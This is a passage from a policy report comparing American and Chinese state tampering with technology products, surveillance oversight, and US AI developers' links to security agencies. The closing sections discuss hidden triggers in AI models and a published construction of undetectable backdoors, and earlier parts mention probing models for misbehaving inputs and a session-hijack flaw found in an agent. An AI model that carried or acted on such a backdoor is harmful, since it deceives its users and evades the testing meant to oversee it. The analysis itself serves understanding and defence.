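| Does a judge approve it first? | No | A court approves the yearly rules for Section 702, but not each directive; judges issue All Writs Act orders | Yes | No |
| Is there a realistic way to refuse? | None known | A court challenge, which has occasionally worked | A review, then a tribunal | An expert assessment, which the government can reject |
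| How secret is it? | Anyone who helps must keep intelligence secrets | Directives are secret, but companies can publish rough totals | A company cannot reveal that it has a notice | Disclosure can bring five years in prison |
| Does it protect foreigners? | Only through a general promise to respect rights | Through an executive order that a president can revoke | Notices must be proportionate, wherever the users live | The ban on systemic weaknesses covers all users |
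| Known uses against products | No published order | The iPhone orders of 2016; Yahoo's mail scanner, if press reports are right | The notice to Apple | None |

Companies can resist government demands more effectively in the United States than in China. An unnamed company defeated a Section 702 directive, a New York judge refused to make Apple unlock a phone, and in 2016 Microsoft won an appeal against a demand for emails stored in Dublin. Congress changed the law after the government lost two of these cases. In 2018 it required companies to hand over data stored abroad, and in 2024 it extended Section 702 to cover the kind of company that had defeated the directive. But the government had to go to Congress for these changes, and the public could see the new wording, while Beijing has never visibly needed to change a law to overcome a company's resistance.

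Britain and Australia have clearer statutory powers to make companies alter their products than China does. Comparing only statutes would make China look fairly mild on this point, so they are not a reliable basis for comparison on their own.

These laws also have little to do with the best-documented American operations. Buying Crypto AG, promoting Dual_EC and opening Cisco's parcels did not require ordering an unwilling company to help, so a company's right to fight orders in court did not protect the foreign customers. The United States can therefore have stronger legal limits than China on compelling companies and still, together with its allies, have a longer record of tampering with products sold to others.

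### Known and alleged Chinese cases

The best evidence of Chinese tampering concerns hackers who broke into software makers, much as the intruders did at Juniper. In September 2020 the US Justice Department announced charges against five Chinese nationals over attacks on more than 100 companies. The department said they had altered software providers' code to install backdoors, which let them attack the providers' customers. Prosecutors accused the Chinese government of sheltering criminals who were useful to it but, as Williams noted, did not directly allege that it had directed the hackers. According to the indictment, one of the men had boasted of his connections to the Ministry of State Security.

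Two similar attacks reached far more computers. In 2017 more than two million people installed an altered version of CCleaner, a British program for tidying up computers. It carried a valid signature, and the attackers sent further malware to only a few dozen machines, mainly at technology companies. In 2018 attackers also used the update system of ASUS, a Taiwanese computer maker, to go after selected targets. Researchers linked both attacks to Chinese hacking groups through shared code and methods. There is strong technical evidence of tampering in both cases but weaker evidence that a state directed it.

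GoldenSpy is the closest known Chinese case of a backdoor in a supplier's own product. In June 2020 the American security company Trustwave reported that a Chinese bank had required a foreign client to install tax software from Aisino, a company controlled by a state-owned aerospace group. Two hours after it was installed, the software silently added a second program that gave outsiders full control of the computer. Within days of Trustwave's report, the software delivered an uninstaller that deleted the hidden program and its traces. Trustwave could not establish who was responsible or what they wanted. The victims were foreign businesses operating in China, not buyers of a Chinese export.

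Huawei has faced the most accusations, but the public evidence against it is thin. The 2012 House report found a potential for abuse but did not conclude that any had occurred. In 2018 Le Monde reported that computers at the African Union's headquarters, which China had built and Huawei had helped equip, had sent data to Shanghai every night for five years. The newspaper relied on unnamed sources, and China called the story absurd. Even if the story is true, it does not show that Huawei knew about the transfers.

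In 2021 Bloomberg reported a more serious allegation, that a Huawei software update had carried malicious code into an Australian carrier's network in 2012 and that Chinese spies had infiltrated the team of technicians who maintained the network. The code reportedly copied communications and then deleted itself. The account is credible because Bloomberg cited several former officials whom Australian agencies had briefed. However, nobody has published the code, and Huawei denied the allegation.

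Bloomberg's best-known story of this kind has held up badly. In 2018, Bloomberg reported that Chinese agents had hidden tiny spying chips on circuit boards made for the American company Supermicro. Apple, Amazon and Supermicro flatly denied the report, and American and British officials said they had no reason to doubt the denials. No one has publicly shown one of the chips.

### More tampering or more disclosure

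The American record is longer partly because more secrets come out in the United States and allied countries. The public learned about Crypto AG through an internal CIA history, about the opened parcels through an NSA contractor, and about Juniper's reasons for adopting Dual_EC through questions in Congress. A Chinese official with similar documents would have fewer journalists to approach and would be in much more danger.

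Disclosure also takes time. The CIA's role in Crypto AG became public half a century after the agency bought the company. Chinese companies only began selling large amounts of network equipment abroad in the 2000s, and their AI models became popular far more recently. If a Chinese operation that began in 2010 stayed secret for as long, it would become public in 2060.

But secrecy cannot explain the whole difference, because people with good access have searched for Chinese backdoors. From 2010 British specialists examined Huawei's products, including source code, at a centre that Huawei paid for. They found serious defects, which the British authorities in 2019 attributed to poor engineering rather than Chinese state interference. The NSA broke into Huawei's network, according to documents that Snowden leaked, to look for evidence of ties to the Chinese military and to spy on other countries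 through the equipment Huawei sold them. Neither search is publicly known to have found a backdoor planted for Beijing.

An agency that found a backdoor might keep quiet to exploit it or to protect its own methods. A well-made backdoor might also pass inspection, as Dual_EC did in Juniper's certified firewalls. Still, Washington spent years trying to persuade its allies to remove Huawei equipment, and a convincing example would have greatly helped its case.

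The United States and its allies also had more opportunities to tamper. For most of the period since 1950, Western companies supplied the world's cipher machines, chips, operating systems and cloud services, while China sold very little that a foreign ministry would use to handle secrets. The list of Western operations would therefore probably be longer even if both sides were equally willing to tamper.

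The most plausible explanation is a combination of greater opportunity and greater disclosure, though nobody can say how much each contributed. A large leak in February 2024 offers a little more evidence. It exposed internal files from i-Soon, a company that hacked foreign governments for Chinese police and intelligence agencies. The files mostly described breaking into targets' systems from outside, not using backdoors that Chinese manufacturers had built into exports. But i-Soon was a fairly minor contractor, and an operation to put a backdoor in a major export would probably have involved very different people.

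## How well courts, oversight bodies and leaks have restrained these powers

More American and allied secrets have become public than Chinese ones, but courts and official watchdogs revealed few of them. The table shows when each of six secrets began, when serious suspicion first became public, and when a company, a court, officials or internal documents confirmed it.

| Secret | Start | First serious public suspicion | Confirmation | Who exposed it |
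|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crypto AG | June 1970, when the BND and CIA bought it | About 1994, after 24 years | February 2020, after 50 years | A former salesman, then journalists who had the agencies' internal histories |
| Dual_EC_DRBG | June 2006, when NIST approved it | August 2007, after 14 months | September 2013, after 7 years, through leaked memos; no official admission | Outside researchers, then Edward Snowden |
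| PRISM | September 2007 | June 2013, after nearly 6 years | June 2013, within days | Snowden |
| Juniper's altered firewalls | By August 2012 | December 2015, after more than 3 years | The same day | Juniper, then outside researchers who worked out what the code did |
| Yahoo's mail scanner | By May 2015 | October 2016, after at least 17 months | None | Journalists citing unnamed sources |
| Britain's notice to Apple | January 2025 | February 2025, within weeks | November 2026, after 22 months | Journalists, then a tribunal |

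Some of these dates are debatable. Crypto AG's secret lasted 60 years if it began with Hagelin's 1960 written agreement. The British tribunal may have confirmed the September 2025 replacement notice rather than the original. Juniper admitted the intrusion in 2015, but the customer who asked for Dual_EC in 2008 is still unknown.

The more recent secrets seem to have come out faster, partly because a secret that began in 2015 can appear in the table only if it came out within 11 years.

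No American court or oversight body was the first to expose any of the five American cases. The surveillance court knew about PRISM, but its job was to supervise the programme in secret. Crypto AG and Dual_EC never came before the court, because buying a company or promoting a standard does not require a surveillance order.

### How often the surveillance court refuses

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court long had a reputation as a rubber stamp. It rejected only 21 applications in roughly its first 40 years, according to The Washington Times (2018), but in 2017 it denied 26 in full and 50 in part.

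Much of that jump probably comes from a change in counting. Since 2015 the law has required the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts to publish yearly totals. The office counts the proposed applications that officials normally submit a week in advance, while the Justice Department counts only final applications, after officials have amended or withdrawn proposals that the judges disliked.

The two methods give very different results for 2025, according to a letter to Congress from the Department of Justice (2026). Of 257 proposed applications, the court granted 157 (61%) as submitted, modified 82, denied 15 in part and denied three in full. By the department's method, the court approved all 250 final applications that involved electronic surveillance, modifying eight of them.

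The lower figure better reflects the judges' work, because a proposal that officials withdraw after a warning has in effect failed. But some modifications may have been trivial, and the totals don't separate those from serious ones.

Neither figure covers the targets chosen under Section 702, whom no judge approves individually. The FBI can also demand certain customer records by national security letter, without going to a judge. In 2025 it made 14,004 such requests about 3,819 foreigners, not counting requests for basic subscriber details.

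### What the court found about the FBI

The court's most damaging findings concern the FBI's searches of Section 702 data for information about Americans. In an opinion of April 2022, published a year later, the court called the FBI's violations "persistent and widespread". Agents had searched for 133 people arrested during the protests after police killed George Floyd, and for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The FBI has also admitted improper searches about people involved in the Capitol riot of January 2021, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026). The court still approved the programme for another year because the FBI had tightened its rules.

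The judges learned of most of these violations from Justice Department lawyers, who audit the FBI's searches and report breaches to the court. Those lawyers can audit only the searches the FBI has logged. In about August 2024 they became concerned about a filter in one FBI system. The FBI did not count using the filter as a search, although it let an agent pick a name from a list of people who had been in contact with a target and read that person's messages.

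CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can’t quit — and can’t explain* (2026) reports that the court's 2026 ruling on the programme found that using such a filter to find information about Americans does count, and that the administration planned to appeal. In April the leaders of the Senate intelligence committee asked for the ruling to be published within 15 days. By 22 June, ten days after the law lapsed, the Congressional Research Service had found no sign that it had been published.

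The FBI's improvement is hard to measure because its official count of searches for Americans omits the filtered searches, and nobody has published how many there were. That count fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. Glenn Gerstell, formerly the NSA's top lawyer, credits the reforms for the drop and says most of the filtered searches would probably have been lawful anyway. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center replies that these searches clearly met the legal definition of a search. The drop is probably real, since it began before the 2024 law and followed stricter FBI rules.

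These findings are evidence that the court can expose and correct misuse. But they concern Americans, and no comparable count of searches for foreigners is public.

### The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board

PCLOB can see classified material but can only give advice. It normally has five members and needs three to conduct official business.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board had its greatest success after Snowden's leaks. In January 2014 it concluded that the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records was illegal and had not made a concrete difference in any terrorism investigation the board examined. Congress ended the bulk collection the following year. But in July 2014 the board found the core of the Section 702 surveillance program lawful and valuable.

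A second report on Section 702, in September 2023, had less effect. The board's three Democrats recommended that agencies get court approval before reading Americans' communications, despite opposition from Biden administration officials, as Tucker reported for the Associated Press. Congress left that requirement out of the 2024 renewal.

On 27 January 2025 President Trump dismissed all three Democrats on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Fires Democrats from Privacy Oversight Board* (2025). One Republican seat was already empty, so only the Republican Beth Williams remained. Two of the dismissed members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued. Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025) reports that Judge Reggie Walton declared their dismissals void in May. Walton wrote that an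 unlimited power to fire members would make them "beholden to the very authority" they oversee, according to The Record's *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules*.

The D.C. Circuit (2025) suspended that ruling in July. In October it put the appeal on hold until the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeal of Trump’s Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir* (2025).

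The *Slaughter* decision of June 2026 weakened the dismissed members' case but didn't settle it. The decision let the president dismiss Federal Trade Commission members because they exercise executive power, such as making binding rules and suing companies (Congressional Research Service, *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*, 2026). PCLOB does neither, so LeBlanc and Felten can argue that the decision doesn't apply to them. They must also persuade the D.C. Circuit that Congress restricted their removal. The case still seemed undecided on 13 November 2026, when James (2026), in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, urged the court to side with the members.

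PCLOB's staff have continued to publish under rules that the full board adopted in October 2024. Their April 2026 report on Section 702, which gave the NSA's high compliance rate, names Beth Williams as the only board member. It praised the programme and warned that the FBI might now be searching for Americans too rarely. The Volokh Conspiracy's *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026) said it made a strong case for renewing the law. Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a campaign group, called it "a BethCLOB report" in comments to Nextgov.

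The staff's figures could still be right despite the dispute. But a foreign customer should give the report's conclusions less weight than those of a full board, because nobody on the board in 2026 was in a position to dissent. In 2014 and 2023, members could publish their disagreements.

### A formula for leaks

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to calculate how long a group can keep a secret. Grimes, a physicist, wanted to test claims such as the theory that NASA faked the moon landings. His model gives every insider the same small chance, p, of leaking in any year, whether deliberately or by accident, and assumes that a single leak ends the secret. If N people know, the chance of exposure within t years is

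L = 1 − e^(−φt), where φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

Here φ is the chance that at least one of the N people leaks in a given year, which the formula treats as constant.

To estimate p, Grimes used three exposed secrets: PRISM, bad forensic work at the FBI, and the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated. For PRISM, he counted the NSA's entire staff of 30,000 as insiders, took six years as the duration, and assumed a 50% chance of exposure by then. This gives a p of 4.09 in a million, the lowest of his three estimates.

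Putting the same numbers back into the formula returns 50%. A simpler formula, 1 − e^(−pNt), gives 51% if p is rounded to 4 in a million, because 0.000004 × 30,000 × 6 is 0.72 and 1 − e^(−0.72) is about 0.51. Grimes found p by assuming the 50% figure, so neither result is new evidence about PRISM. For 50 people over ten years, both formulas give about 0.2%. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) changes the calculation only when the number of insiders varies over time, so it does not affect these figures.

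For small groups, the estimated risk of exposure depends heavily on which case p comes from, where p is the chance that any one person exposes the secret in a given year. The FBI laboratory scandal gives a p of 245 in a million, about 60 times the PRISM figure. For 50 people over ten years, that raises the risk from 0.2% to about 11%. If 50 people had known about Crypto AG throughout its 50 years under the CIA, the estimated chance of exposure would have been 1% with the PRISM figure and 46% with the FBI one.

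Grimes chose the lowest estimate of p, the yearly chance that any one member exposes the secret, to show that huge conspiracies would fail even if their members were very discreet. That choice suits a faked moon landing, but it understates the risk of exposure for small secrets. Most of the NSA's staff probably knew nothing about PRISM. If only 3,000 did, p would be ten times higher, and the risk of exposure for a secret held by 50 people over ten years would be about 2%. Snowden was a contractor, so he may not have been among the 30,000 people Grimes counted.

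Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, raises the more basic objection that all three of Grimes's cases were eventually exposed. Nobody knows how many secrets have never leaked, so three exposed ones cannot establish a typical leak rate. Grimes acknowledges this possible bias but thinks his cautious choices elsewhere outweigh it.

Hagen also disputes the assumption that one leak is enough. Mark Klein, a technician at AT&T, revealed in 2006 that the phone company was giving the NSA access to vast amounts of data. Two NSA employees, Thomas Drake and William Binney, also raised the alarm about the agency's surveillance. Drake tried official channels before going to a reporter, and the government prosecuted him. Snowden had more effect than any of them because he brought documents. The Crypto AG case also supports Hagen's point, since a former head of research told the Swiss police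 the truth decades before the public had proof.

The model also leaves out discovery by outsiders. Microsoft's researchers found the trapdoor in Dual_EC by studying the published design, without help from an insider. If anyone can examine a product, a secret hidden in it may be discovered this way, however few people know about it.

The model's remaining plausible idea is that secrets are harder to keep when more people know them for longer. A programme like PRISM needs analysts, lawyers and staff at every company that hands over data, while choosing a constant for a standard could take a handful of people. But small numbers do not guarantee secrecy. Yahoo's scanner became public within about a year and a half, even though the company at first hid it from its own security team.

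### Reform for citizens, less for foreigners

The best argument for the American system is that disclosure led to changes that outsiders can verify. After Snowden's leaks, Congress ended the bulk collection of phone records and required the court statistics, and NIST withdrew Dual_EC. The findings about the FBI led to many of the 56 changes that Congress made to Section 702 in 2024. Foreign governments and customers can read the redacted rulings and decide whether they trust the safeguards.

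But these reforms came after the powers had been used for years, and they mostly protected Americans. Congress stopped the NSA from collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. Foreigners' main new protection was the executive order of October 2022, which owed more to European judges than to American oversight.

Lawyers disagree about how much of that protection survives *Slaughter*. Propp and Swire (2026), in *No, Trump v. Slaughter does not undo the EU-US data transfer redress*, argue that Europeans can still use the redress system to complain about surveillance. The concern in Verfassungsblog (2026) is mainly the Federal Trade Commission's loss of independence, which affects the supervision of companies rather than spying by intelligence agencies.

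Oversight is weakest against covert sabotage. The mandate of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) covers counterterrorism, so a weakened encryption standard is largely outside it. Congress can question the NSA, but the agency would not answer lawmakers' questions about Juniper. In the known cases of sabotage, foreign customers have relied mainly on leakers, journalists and researchers to expose it.

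### The i-Soon files and silence from China

Secrets have also leaked from China. In February 2024, someone posted more than 500 internal documents from the Chinese hacking contractor i-Soon on GitHub, a code-sharing site. They included contracts, sales brochures and chats in which employees complained about their pay. The documents described targets in at least 20 foreign governments and territories. Two employees told the Associated Press that i-Soon and the Chinese police were investigating the leak. Nobody has publicly identified the leaker.

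In March 2025 American prosecutors charged eight i-Soon employees and two Chinese police officers. They said the hacking ran from about 2016 to 2023 and that the company billed Chinese agencies between $10,000 and $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into. If those dates are right, the operation lasted about as long before the leak as Dual_EC did before Snowden's disclosures.

Snowden's leaks led to hearings, court rulings and a new law in the United States. The i-Soon leak is not known to have led to a public inquiry or a change in the law in China, and the charges came from the United States.

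This difference affects how much a buyer can infer when no sabotage has come to light. Suppose, for illustration, that a sabotage operation has a 50% chance of being exposed within ten years in the United States but only a 10% chance in China. A buyer who starts out thinking such an operation is as likely as not should, after ten years without any sign of one, lower that estimate to 33% for the United States but only to 47% for China. The lack of a proven backdoor in a major Chinese export is therefore weaker evidence that none exists than it would be for an American product. The real chances are unknown, and a small, well-hidden American operation could have far less than a 50% chance of exposure.

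## American AI developers and the security agencies, 2024 to 2026

The RSA and Juniper cases suggest that a supplier's ordinary dealings with security agencies can matter as much as the law. American AI developers have had many such dealings since 2024, most of them public.

### Contracts worth up to $200 million

In January 2024 OpenAI removed the wording in its rules that banned "military and warfare" uses of its models. Meta opened its Llama models to American defence agencies that November, and in February 2025 Google withdrew a pledge not to build AI for weapons or surveillance. In June 2025 the Pentagon gave OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million to build prototypes for military and office work. In July it gave Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts with the same ceiling.

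The actual payments could be much smaller. The Pentagon committed just under $2 million to OpenAI at the start, and even the full $200 million would have been about 2% of OpenAI's revenue at the time, which was $10 billion a year. OpenAI and Anthropic each offered civilian agencies a chatbot for $1.

A large developer could therefore afford to lose a contract like this. Measures like those the Pentagon took against Anthropic are a greater threat, because they put the company's other business at risk. The military is also trying not to depend on any single developer. Cyber Command's chief AI officer, quoted in Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026), said its systems had to let operators switch models, even to "an open-source made-in-China model". So a company that refuses a request may lose the work to a competitor.

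### Models for classified work

In May 2024 Microsoft gave American intelligence agencies a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 on a cloud with no internet connection. Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon began offering Claude to the agencies that November. In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, which refuses less often when users give it classified material. In February 2026, within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, OpenAI agreed to supply models for the Pentagon's classified networks. OpenAI said its terms ruled out domestic surveillance of Americans, but they do not give foreigners the same assurance.

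Government work has changed how models refuse requests, but Anthropic made this change openly and in a separate product, Claude Gov. Foreign customers who pay for ordinary Claude do not receive that product.

Agencies may also use these models to find weaknesses in the public ones. Claude Gov is presumably very similar to the commercial model, and Anthropic cannot see what the Pentagon types into it. An agency could spend months looking for inputs that make Claude Gov misbehave, then try them on the public version, all without copying the weights. There is no public evidence that any agency has used Claude Gov this way, or has taken a developer's weights without permission.

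### Former officials and part-time officers

Paul Nakasone ran the NSA until February 2024. That June he joined OpenAI's board and its safety and security committee, and OpenAI said he would help protect its systems from hackers. Edward Snowden responded by telling people never to trust OpenAI or its products. In August 2025 Anthropic set up a national-security advisory council whose members included David Cohen, a former deputy director of the CIA.

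In June 2025 the US Army swore in four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in its reserve. They were Kevin Weil of OpenAI, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Shyam Sankar of Palantir and Bob McGrew, a former research chief at OpenAI. The Army expected about 120 hours of work a year from each. Reservists have to follow lawful orders while on duty, but this obligation doesn't cover the decisions they make at their companies during the rest of the year.

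People with these connections could pass on an informal request or persuade colleagues to agree to one. They could also warn a company about what the agencies are likely to try. None of this would leave much trace, and nobody has published evidence that any of these people influenced a model's training or gave an agency access to customers' data. Someone who wanted to sabotage an AI model would need help from the people who train it, just as Crypto AG's owners needed a mathematician who knew the secret.

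### Political neutrality as a condition of sale

A July 2025 executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", requires agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and politically neutral. Developers must not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can easily find out about them. A company can meet the neutrality rule by disclosing the instructions it gives the model. The contract can require a company that breaks the rules to pay for removing the model. The White House budget office issued detailed guidance in December 2025.

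The order covers only what the government buys, but a developer may find it cheaper to adjust one model for everybody than to maintain two. OpenAI and Anthropic both published tests of their models' political bias in autumn 2025. Both companies also had commercial reasons to do so, and no one has shown that the order changed a particular answer. This influence is easy to monitor because the rule is public and anyone can put the same political questions to successive versions of a model.

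### Testing before release

NIST, which approved Dual_EC in 2006, also runs the government's main centre for testing AI models. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the centre, then called the US AI Safety Institute, access to major new models before release. The Trump administration later renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed similar agreements in May 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*. The Miami Herald reported that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

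These tests have made at least one product safer. In 2025 CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of the chatbot that operates a computer for its user. Its testers could take over a user's session about half the time by combining the flaws with a known kind of attack. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of learning about them. A tester with other priorities could have kept the flaws secret, as the NSA did with the Windows flaw behind EternalBlue.

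Testing does not require access to customers' prompts, but another arrangement involves scanning them. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after American nuclear weapons, helped Anthropic develop a filter that flags suspicious conversations about such weapons. Anthropic said in August 2025 that it was already running the filter on Claude's traffic. Like Yahoo's mail scanner, the filter searches everyone's messages for something the government worries about, but Anthropic announced it, and there is no sign that the agency sees the conversations.

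The NSA's role grew quickly in 2026. In April, according to Axios, the NSA and CAISI had access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had held back because of its hacking abilities, but the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps defend civilian networks, did not. Defense One (2026) reported that Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, argued in May that it would be "insane" not to give the NSA the most capable hacking tools. His argument supports using the models to hack as well as testing their safety.

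On 2 June President Trump signed an order asking developers to let the government assess their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release (Cameron, 2026). The arrangement is voluntary and gives the government no authority to block a launch (Tech Times, 2026). But developers can't opt out of having the NSA assess their models' hacking abilities (Breaking Defense, 2026). The NSA does this with a classified benchmark and may not tell a company the result. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, objected that companies can't see or contest the benchmark.

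The *CAISI Letter* (Office of Senator Budd, 2026) cited reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings. If those reports are right, customers would learn less about what the government knows of a model's weaknesses while the NSA was learning more.

The NSA does not automatically get access to every model it wants. Parts of the agency lost access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 in June because of White House limits, according to *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 2026). In August its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency wanted access to every model (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). That month the White House told developers that the voluntary programme would not include open-weight models, according to *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (Nextgov/FCW,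 2026). A foreign buyer who dislikes the NSA's early access can therefore choose an American open-weight model that has not gone through the programme, but would lose whatever protection the tests provide.

### The pause in cryptography research

In July 2026 Anthropic was still publishing its models' attacks on encryption. Mythos Preview had found a weakness in HAWK, a signature scheme that NIST was considering as a future standard. For the smallest version of HAWK, the model cut the expected work of recovering a key from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. It had also found a faster attack on a shortened form of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither result threatened a system in use. Anthropic gave the US government copies of both papers before publishing them. It also asked what researchers should do if a model found a flaw with immediate consequences.

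In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported these to the US government and consulted it on "what to disclose and when". The companies did not name the affected algorithms and would not publish their methods or exact discovery dates. They said they saw no immediate threat to the public. They also said they were strengthening safeguards to stop their models, including the ones they sell, from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

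On 2 December the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. In a separate statement that day, however, the NSA and two other federal bodies said there was no immediate and widespread threat, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026).

Accounts differ on who stopped work and who initiated the pause. The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math* reported that OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, had told staff to stop using the company's AI on problems that might break cryptography. On 3 December the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team in close contact with the agency. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography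 Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) said that neither company had confirmed or denied the request by the next day.

Two more reports followed on 6 December. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) wrote for Axios that the administration had asked the companies to pause, but that it was unclear whether all of them had. A Reuters story, republished by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), cited two unnamed sources who said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all paused at the NSA's request. Both sources said Google's cryptography research had almost stopped in November, and one said Anthropic had been waiting since October.

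The companies did not mention a pause in their joint statement. They described testing their models' cryptographic abilities as ongoing and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries. Both accounts could still be true, because a company might halt most of the work and let a few people continue. Anthropic published its solution to the mystery of the NIST curve seeds in October, so its pause either began after that or did not cover historical puzzles.

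The NSA has also shown the companies some proposed rules, according to Reuters. People doing sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry would need US security clearances, and companies would have to limit their customers' ability to find weaknesses. The NSA might require a first look at any significant code-breaking result. Reuters could not determine whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. One of its sources said some foreign cryptographers could lose access to their own research.

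VandeHei claimed more broadly that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration "has rejected or pulled back several models". He compared this to a secret regulatory regime, although he approved of it. He did not name the models, and "rejected" could mean anything from stopping a release to declining to use a model. In May, the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* had reported that officials were not blocking releases. If they have since started to, they are using a power that the June order does not give them.

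### Requests without orders

Much of this has a reasonable explanation. Publishing a serious attack on encryption before anyone can replace the affected systems would be reckless, and a model that can help strangers find such attacks needs safeguards. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast that the government was right to decide how companies handle this work. The NSA urged everyone to move quickly to newer encryption, which it would be unlikely to do if it planned to keep exploiting the old kind indefinitely.

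But the NSA breaks codes as well as protecting them, so it benefits from any delay between a private report and a public warning. VandeHei dates the private conversations to the summer, so the agency may have known about the problem for months. Outsiders can't work out how long, because the companies won't say when they made the discoveries. Nobody has shown that the NSA exploited the weaknesses in the meantime, but a rule giving it the first look would create the same opportunity to do so every time.

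Such a rule would also rest on the familiar assumption that other countries will not find the same flaws. Christopher Soghoian, a security expert, told Reuters, "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." One of Reuters' sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones.

Informal requests are also a problem because they leave companies with no order to challenge in court. The companies have reasons to stay on good terms with the government, which buys their products and controls their exports, so they may agree to things that officials could not lawfully require.

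None of this amounts to covert sabotage. The contracts, appointments and neutrality rule are public. The cryptography pause was secret, but as far as anyone has reported, it stopped research without planting a weakness in a product. There is no public evidence that an American agency has trained a hidden behaviour into a commercial model or asked a developer to do so. The pause suggests that rival companies will quietly go along with an NSA request when they find its purpose reasonable. But it became public within about two months, if it began in October, so these companies might struggle to hide something their staff considered wrong.

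Anthropic's refusal to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance is the clearest evidence that a developer can say no. Hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed a letter supporting the refusal. However, the surveillance limit protected only Americans, so a customer in Brazil can take only some comfort from the company's willingness to fight for it.

### Evaluators inside the companies

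Outside researchers working inside the companies could provide another check. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organisations publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

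People with this kind of access might notice an unexplained training run or hear staff discussing a strange request from an agency. Anyone planning sabotage would have to hide it from them as well as from the company's own researchers. But people with this access mainly assess the models' risks and the companies' safety practices, and they may have no reason to look for government tampering. Working on site also doesn't enable them to find a hidden trigger reliably.

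Secrecy rules could prevent evaluators from seeing the most relevant work. A company that received a Section 702 directive could not freely show it to them. If the NSA's proposed clearance rules take effect, evaluators without a clearance might not be able to examine the cryptography research at all.

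## Whether American models deserve less suspicion than Chinese ones

Nobody has publicly proved that a government planted a hidden behaviour in a commercial AI model, American or Chinese. A buyer therefore has to consider how far the older cases apply to AI, how well the trigger for such a behaviour can be hidden, and how the models have behaved in tests.

### One constant and 671 billion parameters

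Dual_EC's weakness lay in one constant, Q. Cryptographers could explain what its creator could do with it and make the generator safe by choosing a new one. DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from January 2025, has 671 billion parameters. Training adjusts them together, and researchers usually can't say which ones produce a given behaviour, so a suspicious buyer can't replace the doubtful part and keep the rest.

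A saboteur also has a harder job with a model than with Dual_EC. Anyone who knew the secret number d could predict Dual_EC's output every time, whereas a trained trigger may fail on some prompts, go off by accident or weaken when a customer retrains the model. A trigger also gives less direct access. A security hole in a program that the model writes is useful only if somebody installs the program and the saboteur can find it.

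PRISM-style compelled access is possible with hosted models but not with weights on a user's own server. Covert sabotage could affect both, but the operator of a hosted model can add secret instructions to one customer's prompts without hiding anything in the parameters.

### Backdoors that testing cannot find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that some backdoors in models are undetectable in practice. The paper imagines a bank that pays an outside firm to train a classifier that approves or refuses loan applications. The firm keeps a secret key, and anyone with the key can get an application approved by altering a few unimportant digits, such as the last digits of the amount.

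One version works with any classifier and uses digital signatures, the same tool that protects software updates. The firm adds a check that treats some of those unimportant digits as a signature on the rest of the application. The program decides normally unless the signature is valid, in which case it gives whatever answer the key holder wants. An ordinary application has practically no chance of carrying a valid signature, so the bank's tests don't reveal the backdoor. To find an input that triggers it, a tester would have to forge a signature, which cryptographers believe is infeasible.

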